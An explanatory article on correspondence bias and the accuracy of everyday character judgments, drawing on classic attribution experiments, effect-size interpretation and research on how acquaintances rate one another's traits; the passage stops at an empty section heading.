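# Correspondence Bias and the Reliability of Everyday Character Attribution

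## What it means to attribute a trait to someone

Correspondence bias is the tendency to infer a matching trait or attitude from behavior that the situation is enough to explain. A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way, on which people differ. The situation is anything outside a person that affects their behavior, such as instructions, roles and time pressure. Social psychologists have studied the bias since the 1960s, and many consider it one of the most reliable findings about how people judge one another. Personality psychologists, meanwhile, have collected evidence that people describe the traits of those they know well fairly accurately. Both bodies of work bear on how far to trust the everyday judgments of character people make about neighbors, job applicants, politicians and, lately, chatbots.

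### A curt cashier

A customer puts a loaf of bread on the counter and says good morning. The cashier scans the bread, names the price without looking up, and turns to the next person in line.

The customer may conclude that the cashier is rude, which explains the act by a trait. Someone further back in the line, who can see that it reaches the door and that the manager is timing each sale, may explain the same act by the situation. The cashier herself would probably give a different answer, such as that she thought the customer was in a hurry or that she wanted to clear the line before her break.

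Her answer gives her reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires she acted on. Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, illustrate the difference between reasons and traits with a woman, Jessie, who punishes her son. "She thought he broke the window" reports something Jessie could have had in mind as she decided, but "She is a tyrant" does not, because nobody reasons from being a tyrant to the conclusion that a child deserves punishment. If Jessie does have a tyrannical streak, it is part of how she came to have those reasons. So a trait and a reason can both be true of one act. For example, a cashier may put the line first because she cares little about strangers' feelings.

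Psychologists often sort explanations of behavior into "situational" and "dispositional," but explanations that cite a person's reasons are also hard to classify this way. Knobe and Malle point out that "dispositional" can cover anything inside the person, including passing moods and beliefs, or only stable characteristics. If a man runs out of a room because he thinks there is a bear in it, the explanation is dispositional in the broad sense, even though nobody has learned anything about his character. In the narrow sense, it is neither dispositional nor situational. A researcher who counts every inner cause as dispositional will therefore mistake many explanations for character attributions.

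Böhm and Pfister's (2015) study, *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, gives some idea of how often people name a trait when they explain behavior. Fifty psychology students read twenty short descriptions, such as Matthew carrying an old lady's bag home or Harry failing his driving test, and explained each in their own words. Half the students read the descriptions in the first person, as if the behavior were their own. Raters could classify 913 of the answers, and 146 of those, about one in six, named a disposition. Among the answers explaining someone else's behavior, 99 of 455 did. These figures are rough because the category included attitudes and skills as well as traits, and the students were only imagining the scenes. An explanation is also only part of an impression, since the customer might say "she's busy" and still leave thinking a little less of her.

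### From the act to the trait

The psychologist Fritz Heider set out the basic terms of this field in his 1958 book, *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*. According to *The Social Explanatory Styles Questionnaire* (Gill and Andreychik, 2014), Heider thought that ordinary people see one another both as affected by their surroundings and as able to change them. This view led to the distinction between personal causes, such as ability and effort, and environmental causes, such as the difficulty of a task. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) compares the observer to someone watching a balloon rise on a windy day. Any lift that the wind doesn't explain must come from the gas inside. Likewise, if anyone facing the same line and the same manager would have been about as curt as the cashier, none of her curtness can be attributed to her character.

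Over a person's life, personal and environmental causes do not compete for a fixed total, so the balloon is a poor model of a life, though it is a good one for a single act. Gill and Andreychik give the example of a man who lacks confidence because his parents were very critical. Ten years in a badly run shop could likewise have made the cashier brusque everywhere she goes, in which case both her character and the shop explain her behavior.

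In 1965 Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed the theory of correspondent inference, which describes when an observer can infer a trait from an act described by the same word, such as rudeness from a rude act. The observer compares what the actor did with what she could have done instead, and looks for effects that only the chosen act would have. For example, a cashier can complete a sale whether she greets the customer or ignores him, so the completed sale tells him nothing about her character. Only ignoring him saves two seconds and gives offense. When the line is long, most cashiers would want to save the time, so the customer can't tell whether this one minded giving offense. When the shop is empty, she gains nothing by saving two seconds, and the offense is the main effect of her silence. Gill and Andreychik reduce the test to whether the actor intentionally brought about effects that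 most people would try to avoid. It begins to look as if the cashier in the empty shop did.

Harold Kelley's 1967 covariation model applies to an observer who has seen more than one act. The observer uses three kinds of information to work out what the behavior goes along with. If a cashier is curt to a customer, consensus is whether other cashiers are curt to him too, distinctiveness is whether she is curt only to him, and consistency is whether she is curt to him every time he comes in.

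| Are other cashiers curt to him? (consensus) | Is she curt only to him? (distinctiveness) | Is she curt to him on other days? (consistency) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No, to everyone | Yes | Something about her |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Something about him |
| No | Yes | No | Something about that day |

If every cashier in a shop is curt to every customer, the likely cause is something about the shop, perhaps a rule about speed. A regular customer who has met one curt cashier a hundred times, always at the same counter, may have plenty of evidence that she is consistent but still be unable to tell whether her curtness comes from her or her job. Gill and Andreychik phrase one of Kelley's questions as whether the actor behaves this way in many contexts, and to answer it the customer would have to see her somewhere else.

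Personality researchers use "consensus" differently from Kelley. They mean agreement among different judges about the same person, as when three customers all rate one cashier as rude, whereas Kelley means that different people behave the same way in the same situation, as when three cashiers are all curt.

A customer on a first visit has only one act to judge the cashier by. Under Kelley's discounting principle, an observer becomes less confident in one cause of an act on learning that another plausible cause is present. Gilbert and Malone state the rule more strictly, saying that an observer should not infer a disposition from behavior that the situation was enough to produce. A customer who notices the line and becomes less sure that the cashier is rude has followed Kelley's principle, but may still have broken the stricter rule by inferring any rudeness at all.

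### Three claims that often share a name

Correspondence bias is the tendency to infer a matching trait or attitude from behavior that the situation called for. For example, readers took an essay about Fidel Castro as a sign of what its writer believed, even though the essay was assigned. The fundamental attribution error, a name Lee Ross introduced in 1977, is the broader tendency to overrate dispositions and underrate situations when explaining what causes behavior. Many writers, including Gill and Andreychik, treat the two as the same.

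Gilbert and Malone distinguish making an unwarranted judgment about someone's character from underrating the power of the situation. For example, any of four mistakes can lead a customer to judge, without warrant, that a cashier is rude. He may not know that the manager has told her to hurry. He may know this but wrongly expect most cashiers to smile anyway. He may expect a harried cashier and therefore hear a flat "four-fifty" as a snap. Or he may form an impression of rudeness at once, then remember the line and correct the impression too little. Only the unrealistic expectation of a smile amounts to underrating the power of the situation.

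Underestimating the power of a situation can also lead people to infer too little about someone's character. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they believed were severe electric shocks. People who hear about the set-up typically underestimate how many participants obeyed. By Gilbert and Malone's reasoning, they should also misjudge the participants who refused, because they will assume anyone would have refused and so overlook a real sign of character.

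An experimenter can demonstrate correspondence bias by assigning behavior at random and checking whether observers still judge the actors differently. But showing that people overrate traits in general requires measuring both how much influence people credit to traits and how much influence traits have. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) wrote that they knew of no study that had compared the two in numbers, even though the idea that people overrate traits had been famous for four decades.

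The actor-observer asymmetry, which Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed in the early 1970s, is the hypothesis that people explain their own acts by situations and other people's acts by traits. It concerns a difference between points of view, so if the customer blames the cashier's manners and the cashier blames the line, the asymmetry is there whichever of them is right. The evidence is mixed. Böhm and Pfister's students named dispositions 99 times when explaining other people and 47 times when explaining themselves. But Böhm and Pfister also cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies in which the average effect was around zero, though differences appeared under certain conditions, such as when answers were free-form. Knobe and Malle think the original hypothesis used the wrong distinction. In their view, observers cite more traits and actors cite more reasons, and since reasons also lie inside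 a person, "I wanted to clear the line" is not a situational explanation.

### Traits on a scale, and how to read the numbers

"Rude" is one of a great many words for character. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert drew up a list of 4,504 English adjectives for lasting traits. Later researchers looked for groups of words that tend to apply to the same people (someone whom others call hard-working is more likely to be called prepared, and less likely to be called messy) and arrived at five broad dimensions, the Big Five:

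- openness to experience: imagination and curiosity
- conscientiousness: diligence and self-control
- extraversion: sociability and boldness
- agreeableness: kindness and willingness to cooperate
- neuroticism: proneness to anxiety and low mood

Each trait is a continuous scale with most people somewhere in the middle. The customer, who has watched the cashier for twenty seconds, is therefore judging her to be less agreeable than most people.

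Research on how accurate such verdicts are reports its results mostly in two statistics. One is the correlation, written *r*, which measures how well one variable predicts another. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing one variable doesn't help predict the other along a straight line. Suppose friends rate 100 people as kind and 100 as unkind, and half of the 200 later stop to help a stranger. Funder and Ozer describe a simple conversion for such a case, in which halving *r*, multiplying by 100 and adding 50 gives the percentage of people rated kind who helped. If *r* = .30, 65 of the 100 people rated kind helped, compared with 35 of the 100 rated unkind. When both variables are continuous scales split at the middle, dividing *r* by three instead of two is more accurate, and the split is about 60 to 40.

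Funder and Ozer call it misleading to square a correlation and report that *r* = .30 "explains only 9%" of the variance, as many authors do. They borrow an example in which someone tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The correlation with the total payoff is .45 for the nickel and .89 for the dime, a ratio of one to two that matches the coins' values. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80%, which wrongly suggests that a dime is worth four nickels.

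A standardized difference, written *d*, is the gap between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread within the groups. If observers rate one set of actors half a standard deviation ruder than another set, *d* is 0.5, and with bell-shaped distributions the average rating in the ruder set exceeds about 69% of the ratings in the other. For groups of equal size the two statistics convert by

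*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4)

so that *d* = 0.5 corresponds to *r* = .24, and *r* = .30 to a *d* of about 0.63.

Whether a correlation of .30 is large depends on what it is compared with. Funder and Ozer list several correlations for comparison: .11 between taking antihistamines and relief from a runny nose, .26 between being male and weighing more, and .44 between height and weight among American adults. In one survey of 708 pooled results from social and personality psychology, the average was .19. Given these comparisons, they call .20 medium and .30 large, and they suspect that most reported values of .40 or more are overestimates. *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* objects that benchmarks based on the spread of results across a whole field ignore the setting, participants and methods of the study at hand. The objection is fair, but a reader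 with no benchmark at all is worse off. Results from small samples call for particular caution. Funder and Ozer cite a large replication project in which even the findings that held up were about half their original size.

### What the judgment is for

A character judgment can help predict what someone will do even when the trait is only weakly related to any single action. Robert Abelson calculated that the correlation between a major-league baseball player's batting skill and the result of a single turn at bat is about .06, which is almost useless for predicting that result. But a regular player bats about 550 times in a season, and over that many turns, differences in batting skill separate teams that reach the playoffs from teams that finish last. By the same arithmetic, a slight difference in agreeableness would barely help a customer predict how a clerk will behave tomorrow morning,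 but it could matter a good deal to a manager choosing whom to put at the counter for a year. Funder and Ozer add that small effects do not always accumulate this way, since people get used to things and some influences fade with repetition.

People also judge character simply to describe someone, as in a reference letter or in gossip. A description should fit that person better than it fits other people. "Basically pleasant" is true of most cashiers, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Later experience may also never correct a mistaken description, since an employer who reads one wrong sentence in a reference may never meet the applicant. How reliable a description needs to be depends on how people use it.

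The remaining use is to say whether someone is still the same individual, but ordinary speech is ambiguous about this. "She's not the same person since she changed jobs" usually means that her ways have changed. Philosophers distinguish qualitative similarity, which is being alike in properties, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. The cashier who has become warm and talkative is unlike her earlier self, but she is still the woman who signed the lease on her apartment. Her twin sister may be as curt as the cashier used to be, but she is a different person.

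Settling questions of numerical identity requires an identity criterion, which states what makes something at one time the same thing as something at another time. Philosophers have proposed continuity of the body, of memory, and of psychology more broadly. If the right criterion does not include character, even a perfect judgment of character is only a clue to identity, just as a familiar manner on the telephone is a clue that the caller is your sister.

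Character is a weak clue to a person's identity when many people share it. Sorting people as above or below average on each of the Big Five traits gives 32 possible profiles. If the traits were independent, a town of 32,000 would have about a thousand people with any given profile. Finer measurement would shrink those groups, but only as far as the accuracy of the judgments allows. Comparing someone's character over time also requires two judgments, each with its own error. A customer who found a cashier rude in December and kind in February may have noticed a change in her character, or only the effect of shorter lines after Christmas.

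## The case that people read too much character into behavior

A customer who can't tell whether one cashier is friendlier than another because of a kinder character or a shorter line has good reason to withhold judgment. Beginning in the 1960s, the social psychologists Edward Jones, Lee Ross, Richard Nisbett and Daniel Gilbert argued that people in this position tend to attribute the behavior to character anyway. Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which the experimenter had told the observers about the situation.

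The suspicion that people read too much character into behavior predates the experiments. Gilbert and Malone trace it to a 1931 essay by Kurt Lewin, who compared the psychology of his day to Aristotle's physics. Aristotle thought a stone falls because of a property in the stone, whereas modern physicists explain the fall by the relation between the stone and its surroundings. Lewin wanted psychologists to explain behavior as modern physicists explain the fall. In 1949 Gustav Ichheiser made a similar complaint about ordinary people. He called their habit of explaining conduct by personality a kind of "social blindness," and thought it had kept the privileged from understanding people who lived in "an invisible jail." Hardly anyone followed this up until Jones came across the same habit by accident.

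### Essays about Castro

Jones was testing his own theory of correspondent inference, under which observers should learn very little about a person from an act that someone else dictated. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) predicted more specifically that whether a writer had a choice should matter a great deal to what observers infer about his opinion if he defends an unpopular position, but hardly at all if he defends a popular one, since they would have guessed that opinion anyway.

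In the first experiment, 51 students at Duke University read an essay of about 200 words on Castro's Cuba. They believed that a student at another university had written it in a political science exam, and Jones and Harris had given it C+ arguments and a few spelling errors to make this believable. Depending on the version, the exam question told the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, to criticize it, or to choose either side. Each reader then answered ten questions about Cuba as they thought the writer honestly would. Scores could range from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favorable). The readers' own views averaged 32.

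The second experiment, with 97 students, presented the essay as a draft of the opening statement in a college debate. The team's adviser had either picked the debater's side or let him choose.

| Average attitude readers attributed to the writer | Chose to defend Castro | Chose to attack Castro | Told to defend Castro | Told to attack Castro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answer | 59.6 | 17.4 | 44.1 | 22.9 |
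| Debate opening | 57.7 | 22.9 | 41.3 | 23.7 |

If readers had treated the instructions as a full explanation of the essay, the last two figures in each row would have been about equal. In the first experiment they were 21 points apart, half the 42-point gap for writers who chose their side, so readers allowed for the exam question, but only about halfway. Dividing the gap between the assigned essays by the spread of the ratings gives a *d* of roughly 2.6 for the exam answer and 2.0 for the debate opening. These effects are very large for psychology, but the groups were small.

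The prediction about popular and unpopular opinions failed in the first experiment and held in the second, where having a choice changed the ratings of pro-Castro writers by 16 points and those of anti-Castro writers by less than one. The theory predicted fairly well when readers would adjust their judgments, but it did not predict the gap that remained between ratings of the two groups when writers had no choice.

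Individual readers differed a good deal around these averages. In the first experiment, ratings of the assigned pro-Castro essay had more than eight times the variance of ratings in any other group. Some readers seem to have taken the essay at face value, while others discounted it almost completely. A reader's own opinion of Castro may have influenced this, since it correlated .50 with the opinion the reader attributed to the writer, and .93 in the matching group of the second experiment. The two groups had only ten and seven readers, so neither correlation is strong evidence by itself. But the spread in ratings does mean that the bias is a group tendency that many individuals don't show.

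To check whether readers had missed or doubted the instructions, Jones and Harris asked the students in the second experiment how much choice the debater had. Those who read the assigned pro-Castro speech answered about 2 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. The researchers also had some students first write an assigned pro-Castro speech themselves, so that they would know what it was like. These students rated another person told to defend Castro at 43.8, compared with 38.6 among students who had not written a speech, a difference that chance could easily produce.

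A less famous part of the same experiment is at least as telling, because the debater partly disobeyed. Some students read a speech that mixed arguments for and against Castro. A debater who hedges when told to defend Castro should look firmly opposed to him. Yet readers rated this debater's support for Castro at 33, close to their own average and well above the 24 they gave debaters who had attacked him on command. They also rated a debater who hedged when told to attack Castro as no more sympathetic to him than one who had defended him on command.

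In the third experiment, Jones and Harris changed the topic to racial segregation and played tape recordings to 125 men. The speaker, who had either a northern or a southern accent, received a printed list of arguments, so a fluent speech was not evidence that he had thought of them himself. On a scale from 15, most in favor of segregation, to 105, most opposed, listeners put the northerner at 60 when he had to speak for segregation and at 90 when he had to speak against it. They put the southerner at 48 and 73, respectively. Listeners' guesses about the speaker's views also differed on topics the speech didn't mention, such as the rights of labor unions, which suggests that they were inferring a whole political outlook from the assigned words.

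Jones and Harris acknowledged that even a writer with no choice of side chooses his words, and that a reader might fairly learn something from them. They expected the effect to disappear if the speaker simply read out a text someone had handed him. Later researchers have cited this freedom over wording to argue that the inference is partly rational. Jones and Harris themselves concluded that readers found the performance more informative than a rational analysis would allow.

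### The quiz game

Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz's 1977 quiz experiment constrained behavior more tightly, since a debater can in principle refuse to defend Castro, but a contestant can't give an answer he doesn't know. The experimenters arbitrarily assigned people to be questioner or contestant in a mock game show. The questioners wrote the questions from their own obscure knowledge, so the contestants missed many of them.

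Both the spectators of the game and the contestants concluded that the questioners were brighter, but the questioners did not consider themselves brighter. One plausible reason is that they knew how many subjects they had avoided while writing their questions.

Stanford University's obituary of Ross quotes him describing a similar experience. He found that he, too, could ask questions based on bits of knowledge he happened to have, and he learned how much power comes from setting the agenda.

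*Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996) suggests instead that the players were being modest. Good manners would lead a questioner to play down his own cleverness and a contestant to praise the questioner's. The effect recurred among the study's Australian players. But modesty can't easily explain the onlookers' judgments, since they had no performance of their own to be modest about.

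Walker, Christenfeld and Vul, in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*, defend the onlookers, arguing that their judgments are reasonable.

Ross thought the essay and quiz results had a common source. As Gilbert and Malone describe his argument, people mistake strong situations for weak ones, so they treat a person under heavy pressure as if that person were acting freely. He believed this also explained why Milgram's obedience experiments surprised everyone who heard about them. People could even make the same mistake about their own behavior. In a 1959 experiment, participants told a small lie because the experimenter politely asked them to, and Ross argued that they failed to notice how much pressure a polite request can exert.

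### Categorize, characterize, correct

Underestimating the situation can't be the whole story, because people sometimes know perfectly well what a situation does and still fail to allow for it. Gilbert's explanation is that allowing for it takes effort. Building on work by Yaacov Trope and George Quattrone, Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), in *On Cognitive Busyness*, divided the judgment of a person into three steps:

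1. Categorization: the observer identifies the act. The cashier is being curt.
2. Characterization: the observer infers a matching trait. She is a rude person.
3. Correction: the observer adjusts for the situation. The line is long, so perhaps she is less rude than she seems.

On this account, the first two steps are quick and nearly effortless, and the third is slow and deliberate. Psychologists call the second step a spontaneous trait inference when the observer makes it without intending to. Gilbert and Malone cite studies from the 1980s, several by Laraine Winter and James Uleman, as evidence that people make such inferences under many conditions.

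Under this model, distracting an observer should impair the third step first, even when the observer knows all about the situation. We would not expect this if the bias came simply from ignorance of the situation.

Gilbert and colleagues showed 47 women seven short, silent clips of another woman talking to a stranger. In five of the clips, she looked very anxious. Subtitles named the topic of each conversation. For half the viewers, the topics in those five clips were embarrassing, such as her sexual fantasies or a public humiliation. For the other half, they were topics like world travel and great books. Anyone might look anxious while describing her fantasies to a stranger, so the first group had less reason than the second to think the woman was an anxious person.

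Half the viewers in each group also had to memorize the seven topics in order. This was a clever distraction because it made the busy viewers rehearse the information they needed for the correction. Afterward, all the viewers rated how anxious the woman was in her daily life, on scales from 1 to 13.

| Average rating of the woman's lasting anxiety | Viewers who only watched | Viewers who also memorized the topics |
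|---|---|---|
| Dull topics | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Embarrassing topics | 7.8 | 8.9 |

The viewers who had no other task took the topics into account when rating the woman. The busy viewers rated her about the same whichever subtitles they saw. Yet they remembered the topics better, scoring 11.8 out of 14 on a memory test, compared with 10.3 for the other viewers. The same pattern appeared when viewers predicted how nervous she would be in new situations, such as discovering a run in her stockings at a job interview.

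The busy viewers made mistakes in both directions. Compared with the other viewers, they saw too much anxiety in the woman discussing embarrassing topics and too little in the woman discussing dull ones. Distraction made them neglect the situation, which is somewhat different from making them more inclined to explain behavior by traits.

The evidence is limited, because each group had only about a dozen viewers and the key statistical test only just reached the conventional threshold. Gilbert and colleagues also report that, among busy viewers who saw the embarrassing topics, those who remembered more of them rated the woman as more anxious (a correlation of .56). In a group of eleven, a correlation of that size reaches the conventional threshold only if the researchers predicted its direction in advance, as they had.

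Their second experiment returned to assigned speeches, this time on abortion. Students listened to a man read a speech for or against legal abortion, knowing that the experimenter had assigned his side at random. Half of them expected to write and deliver an assigned speech themselves later in the session. One might think that this would make them more sympathetic to his position. Instead, the prospect seems to have preoccupied them. On a 13-point scale, listeners with no speech to prepare put the two speakers 3.3 points apart, and listeners who expected to give one put them 6.4 points apart. (Gilbert and colleagues had first excluded 16 of the 63 students, who suspected that the speaker was a recording.)

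If busyness causes the bias, it's odd that students sitting quietly in a laboratory show it at all. Gilbert and colleagues answer that people rarely give a task their full attention, especially a dull videotape, and that a little distraction produces a little bias. They describe the bias as very reliable but very small. In their own speech experiment, however, the 3.3-point gap among undistracted listeners amounts to a *d* of about 1.4, which is a large effect. Either those listeners were much more distracted than they seemed, or something besides busyness contributed to the bias.

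### Four causes and a doubtful fifth

Gilbert and Malone came to think that correspondence bias has more than one cause. Each of the customer's four possible mistakes about the cashier corresponds to a cause they propose: not knowing about the situation, expecting the wrong behavior in it, misperceiving the act, and correcting too little.

Situations are easy to miss because many are invisible. A parent's threat or a social norm may exist only in the mind of the person it constrains. Even an observer who sees the situation may not see it as the actor does. Gilbert and Malone imagine a senator who gives a speech for abortion rights to a feminist group. Her audience would normally explain the speech, but if she mistakenly believes she is addressing a convention of Catholic priests, giving it takes conviction. People are poor at this kind of perspective-taking. In one of Boaz Keysar's experiments,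 participants knew that Linda had disliked a restaurant, and read a note in which she called it marvelous. They recognized the sarcasm and expected the man who had recommended the restaurant to recognize it too, though he didn't know she had disliked it.

People often guess what others would do by imagining what they would do themselves, and they get their own behavior wrong. Steven Sherman asked college students whether they would write an essay against their own beliefs if an experimenter requested it. Nearly three quarters said no, whereas in actual experiments almost everyone agrees. This error may help explain the Castro results. Jones and Harris assumed their readers would admit that they too would write such an essay under orders. But a reader who thinks he would have refused has a reason, though a bad one, to infer that a writer who complied sympathized with Castro.

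Observers can also overestimate how strongly a situation affects behavior. In a 1958 experiment by Lloyd Strickland, people who had closely supervised a worker attributed too much of his honest performance to their supervision and so underrated his honesty.

The third cause is stranger because it comes from knowing about the situation. Melvin Snyder and Arthur Frankel showed people a silent film of a woman in an interview and told them that the topic was either politics or sex. Viewers who learned the topic after the film sensibly allowed for it and judged her a less anxious person if told it was sex, but those who learned it beforehand judged her a more anxious one. Expecting her to be nervous, they apparently saw extra nervousness in ambiguous gestures. Suppose the topic would make anyone anxious by an amount *x*, and the viewer perceives *x* + *n*. Subtracting *x* for the topic still leaves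 *n*, which the viewer attributes to the woman's character. Gilbert's undistracted viewers also knew the topics as they watched but didn't make this error, perhaps because the woman in his film was so plainly anxious that there was little room for interpretation.

The fourth cause is that people fail to correct their first judgments of character when they are mentally busy. Other studies by Gilbert and his collaborators produced this failure with quite different distractions, including remembering digits, searching a display, and trying to make a good impression.

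Many psychologists would add a fifth cause, that actors are conspicuous and their surroundings are not. Fritz Heider wrote that behavior tends to "engulf the total field," and others took him to mean that people attribute an act to whatever catches their eye. Gilbert and Malone reviewed the four studies usually cited for this claim and found almost no support in them. In the best known, Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske seated observers to give them a better view of one of two people in conversation. The observers thought this person had more influence over the conversation, but they were no more inclined to explain the person's behavior by disposition. Gilbert and Malone conclude that conspicuous behavior matters only insofar as it keeps people from noticing or using facts about the situation.

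Douglas Krull found a more serious limit on the whole account in 1993. He had some observers try to learn about the situation instead of the person, for example by judging how upsetting a conversation topic was. According to Gilbert and Malone, these observers took the steps in reverse order, first concluding that the topic must be upsetting and only then considering that the woman might be the nervous type. When Krull kept them busy, they failed to make that adjustment and attributed too much of her behavior to the topic. So the error depends on what the observer is trying to learn. A customer wondering what the cashier is like will tend to overrate her rudeness, and one wondering whether the shop is a bad place to work may overrate its effect on her. Most of the classic experiments asked only about the person.

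### From the laboratory to the counter

The essay result, at least, is easy to reproduce. In 1990, Jones called it a candidate for the most robust and repeatable finding in social psychology (quoted in Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022). According to Gilbert and Malone, dozens of experiments in the ten years after the original ruled out simple explanations, such as readers misunderstanding the instructions. Students at Carleton College have repeated the exercise for more than twenty years with essays on school vouchers, and most believe the writer favors the side the instructor assigned. Because the materials stay the same from year to year, the Carleton results are better evidence that the effect lasts than that it holds for every kind of essay.

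Some people are more prone to the bias than others, and it can cost them money. *Correspondence Bias: Measurement, Consequences, and Correction* links it to difficulty in separating a fund's performance from the market's, in a task where people's investments affected their pay. If a fund and the whole market both rise by 10% in a year, the fund's manager has shown no particular skill, and crediting the manager is like crediting someone's character for behavior the situation produced. The paper also reports that presenting information about the situation in a form that was easier to process reduced the bias among the people most prone to it, as one would expect if correction takes effort.

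This evidence doesn't establish how often people make the mistake in daily life. Experimenters choose situations whose power they expect people to underestimate, because those make interesting experiments. Gilbert and Malone concede that such studies are among the worst ways to find out what people usually do. They are also unconvinced by the reply that people obviously get along well enough, and point to how many people divorce someone they thought they knew.

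People may also make the mistake without ever finding out. Gilbert and Malone describe the night manager of a convenience store in a rough neighborhood, whose job would make almost anyone suspicious of strangers. A customer who decides that the manager is a distrustful man has drawn an unwarranted conclusion. But the customer sees him only at work, where he is suspicious every night, so he keeps acting as the customer expects.

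## The case that acquaintances judge character well

The night manager's wife can judge whether he is a distrustful man better than his customers can, because she has also seen him with his children, with his in-laws and on vacation, where he has little reason to fear a robbery. Most experiments on correspondence bias instead asked strangers to judge someone from a single act, often one that the experimenter had arranged. Since the mid-1980s, David Funder, David Kenny, Simine Vazire and other psychologists have studied how people judge character with better evidence. They ask spouses, friends and colleagues to rate someone's traits, and then check the ratings for accuracy.

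### What would make a rating right

Acquaintances' ratings are hard to check because nobody has a list of a person's true traits to compare them with. In *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a chapter of his W. W. Norton textbook, Funder writes that this problem helped keep most psychologists away from the subject for about thirty years. Some believed that any test of accuracy would only compare one person's opinion with another's. Funder suggests treating a judgment of character like a personality test and looking for different kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion. He compares this to identifying a duck by whether it looks, walks, swims and quacks like one. Something that passes all four tests is probably a duck, though it could be a very good machine.

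The evidence for accurate judgments of character is agreement with the person's self-ratings, agreement among judges, and successful prediction of behavior or later events such as grades. Any of these can mislead on its own. The night manager's wife may agree with his description of himself because she has heard it for twenty years, and the description may be wrong. Two customers may agree that he is unfriendly because both expect night managers to be. Successful prediction is less likely to mislead, but his customers predict his behavior correctly even if they are wrong about his character.

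A prediction can also fail when the judgment behind it is sound. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, found that other people's ratings of students' agreeableness had a correlation of .01 with the students' grades. The raters could still have judged agreeableness accurately, since kind students may get the same grades as unkind ones.

### The judge who calls everyone average

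Agreement with self-ratings has another problem, which Lee Cronbach worked out in the 1950s. Researchers at the time often asked a judge to fill out a questionnaire as the judge thought another person had, and counted a close match as a sign of insight. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed that a judge could get a close match without knowing anything about the person. Suppose three cashiers rate themselves from 0 to 10 on three traits:

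| | Honest | Talkative | Quarrelsome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cleo | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 8 | 5 | 2 |

A judge who has never met the three cashiers, but knows what cashiers are generally like, gives each of them the ratings 8, 5 and 2. Each rating is within a point of the cashier's own. His ratings correlate at least .97 with each cashier's self-ratings, even though he doesn't know which of them talks the most.

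A colleague who knows exactly how the three differ but grades harshly might put every rating one point too low. Cronbach measured error by squaring each miss and adding up the squares. On that measure the colleague has an error of 9, compared with 6 for the judge who has never met the cashiers, so the stranger looks more accurate.

Cronbach divided the total error into four components:

- Elevation is whether the judge's ratings are too high or too low overall. This is the harsh colleague's only error.
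- Differential elevation is whether the judge knows which people have higher ratings than others across all the traits together.
- Stereotype accuracy is whether the judge knows which traits get high ratings in general, for instance that most people call themselves honest.
- Differential accuracy is whether the judge knows who stands out on a particular trait, once the other differences are out of the way. This is where the judge who calls everyone average goes wrong.

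He also showed that a judge with some real insight can do worse than one who makes no distinctions. Let *t* be the standard deviation of people's true scores on a trait, *j* the standard deviation of the judge's ratings, and *r* the correlation between the two. Leaving elevation aside, the judge's average squared error on that trait is

*j*² + *t*² − 2*rjt*

If *t* is 1, a judge who gives everyone the same rating has a *j* of 0 and an error of 1. A judge with a correlation of .40 whose ratings vary as much as people really do has an error of 1.2. The error is smallest when *j* equals *r* times *t*, so this judge should shrink the differences to 40% of their real size, which lowers the error to 0.84. In Cronbach's example, a teacher guessing pupils' IQs might spread the guesses from 70 to 130 or only from 90 to 110. The narrower spread is safer unless the teacher is a very good judge. Cronbach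 cites evidence from N. L. Gage that judges predicted a stranger's answers better by describing a typical member of the stranger's group than by trying to describe the individual.

Psychologists now distinguish normative accuracy, which comes from describing someone as the average person is, from distinctive accuracy, which comes from describing how the person differs from the average. Lees, Young and Waytz (2022) point out that a raw correlation between how people think others see them and how others actually see them reflects both kinds of accuracy. According to the W. W. Norton chapter, people who understood what most people are like reported more support from others and more satisfaction with life, while skill at telling people apart seemed to bring little benefit. But the claim that acquaintances judge character well must mean that they can tell people apart.

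Researchers can deal with much of Cronbach's problem by correlating ratings of one trait across many people. A judge who gives every cashier a 5 for talkativeness then gets no credit, because ratings that never vary can't correlate with anything. Connelly and Ones included only correlations of this kind.

### Whose doing is the rating?

In most studies a different friend rates each person, so the ratings reflect how generous or harsh each friend is as well as what the person is like. Kenny's social relations model separates the judge's contribution to a rating from that of the target, the person being judged. In the usual method, described by Rau et al. (2022), everyone in a small group rates everyone else, which lets researchers divide each rating into parts.

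Suppose the staff of a shop rate one another's kindness and the average rating is 6. Dana's ratings tend to be a point below other people's, and the staff tend to rate Ana a point above average. From this one would expect Dana to give Ana a 6, but she gives her an 8:

8 = 6 (average) − 1 (judge) + 1 (target) + 2 (relationship)

Apart from any random error, the last two points reflect how Dana sees Ana in particular. They aren't necessarily a mistake, because Ana may really be kinder to Dana than to anyone else.

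Only the target effect reflects what the judges agree on. In 1994 Kenny and colleagues pooled 32 studies to estimate its size. Connelly and Ones report that among strangers the target usually accounted for less than 10% of the variation in ratings, except for extraversion, where the figure was about 30%. Among long-term acquaintances, it was 25% to 30% for all the traits. So even when acquaintances rate one another, most of the variation comes from the raters, their particular relationships, and error.

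### From a trait to a verdict

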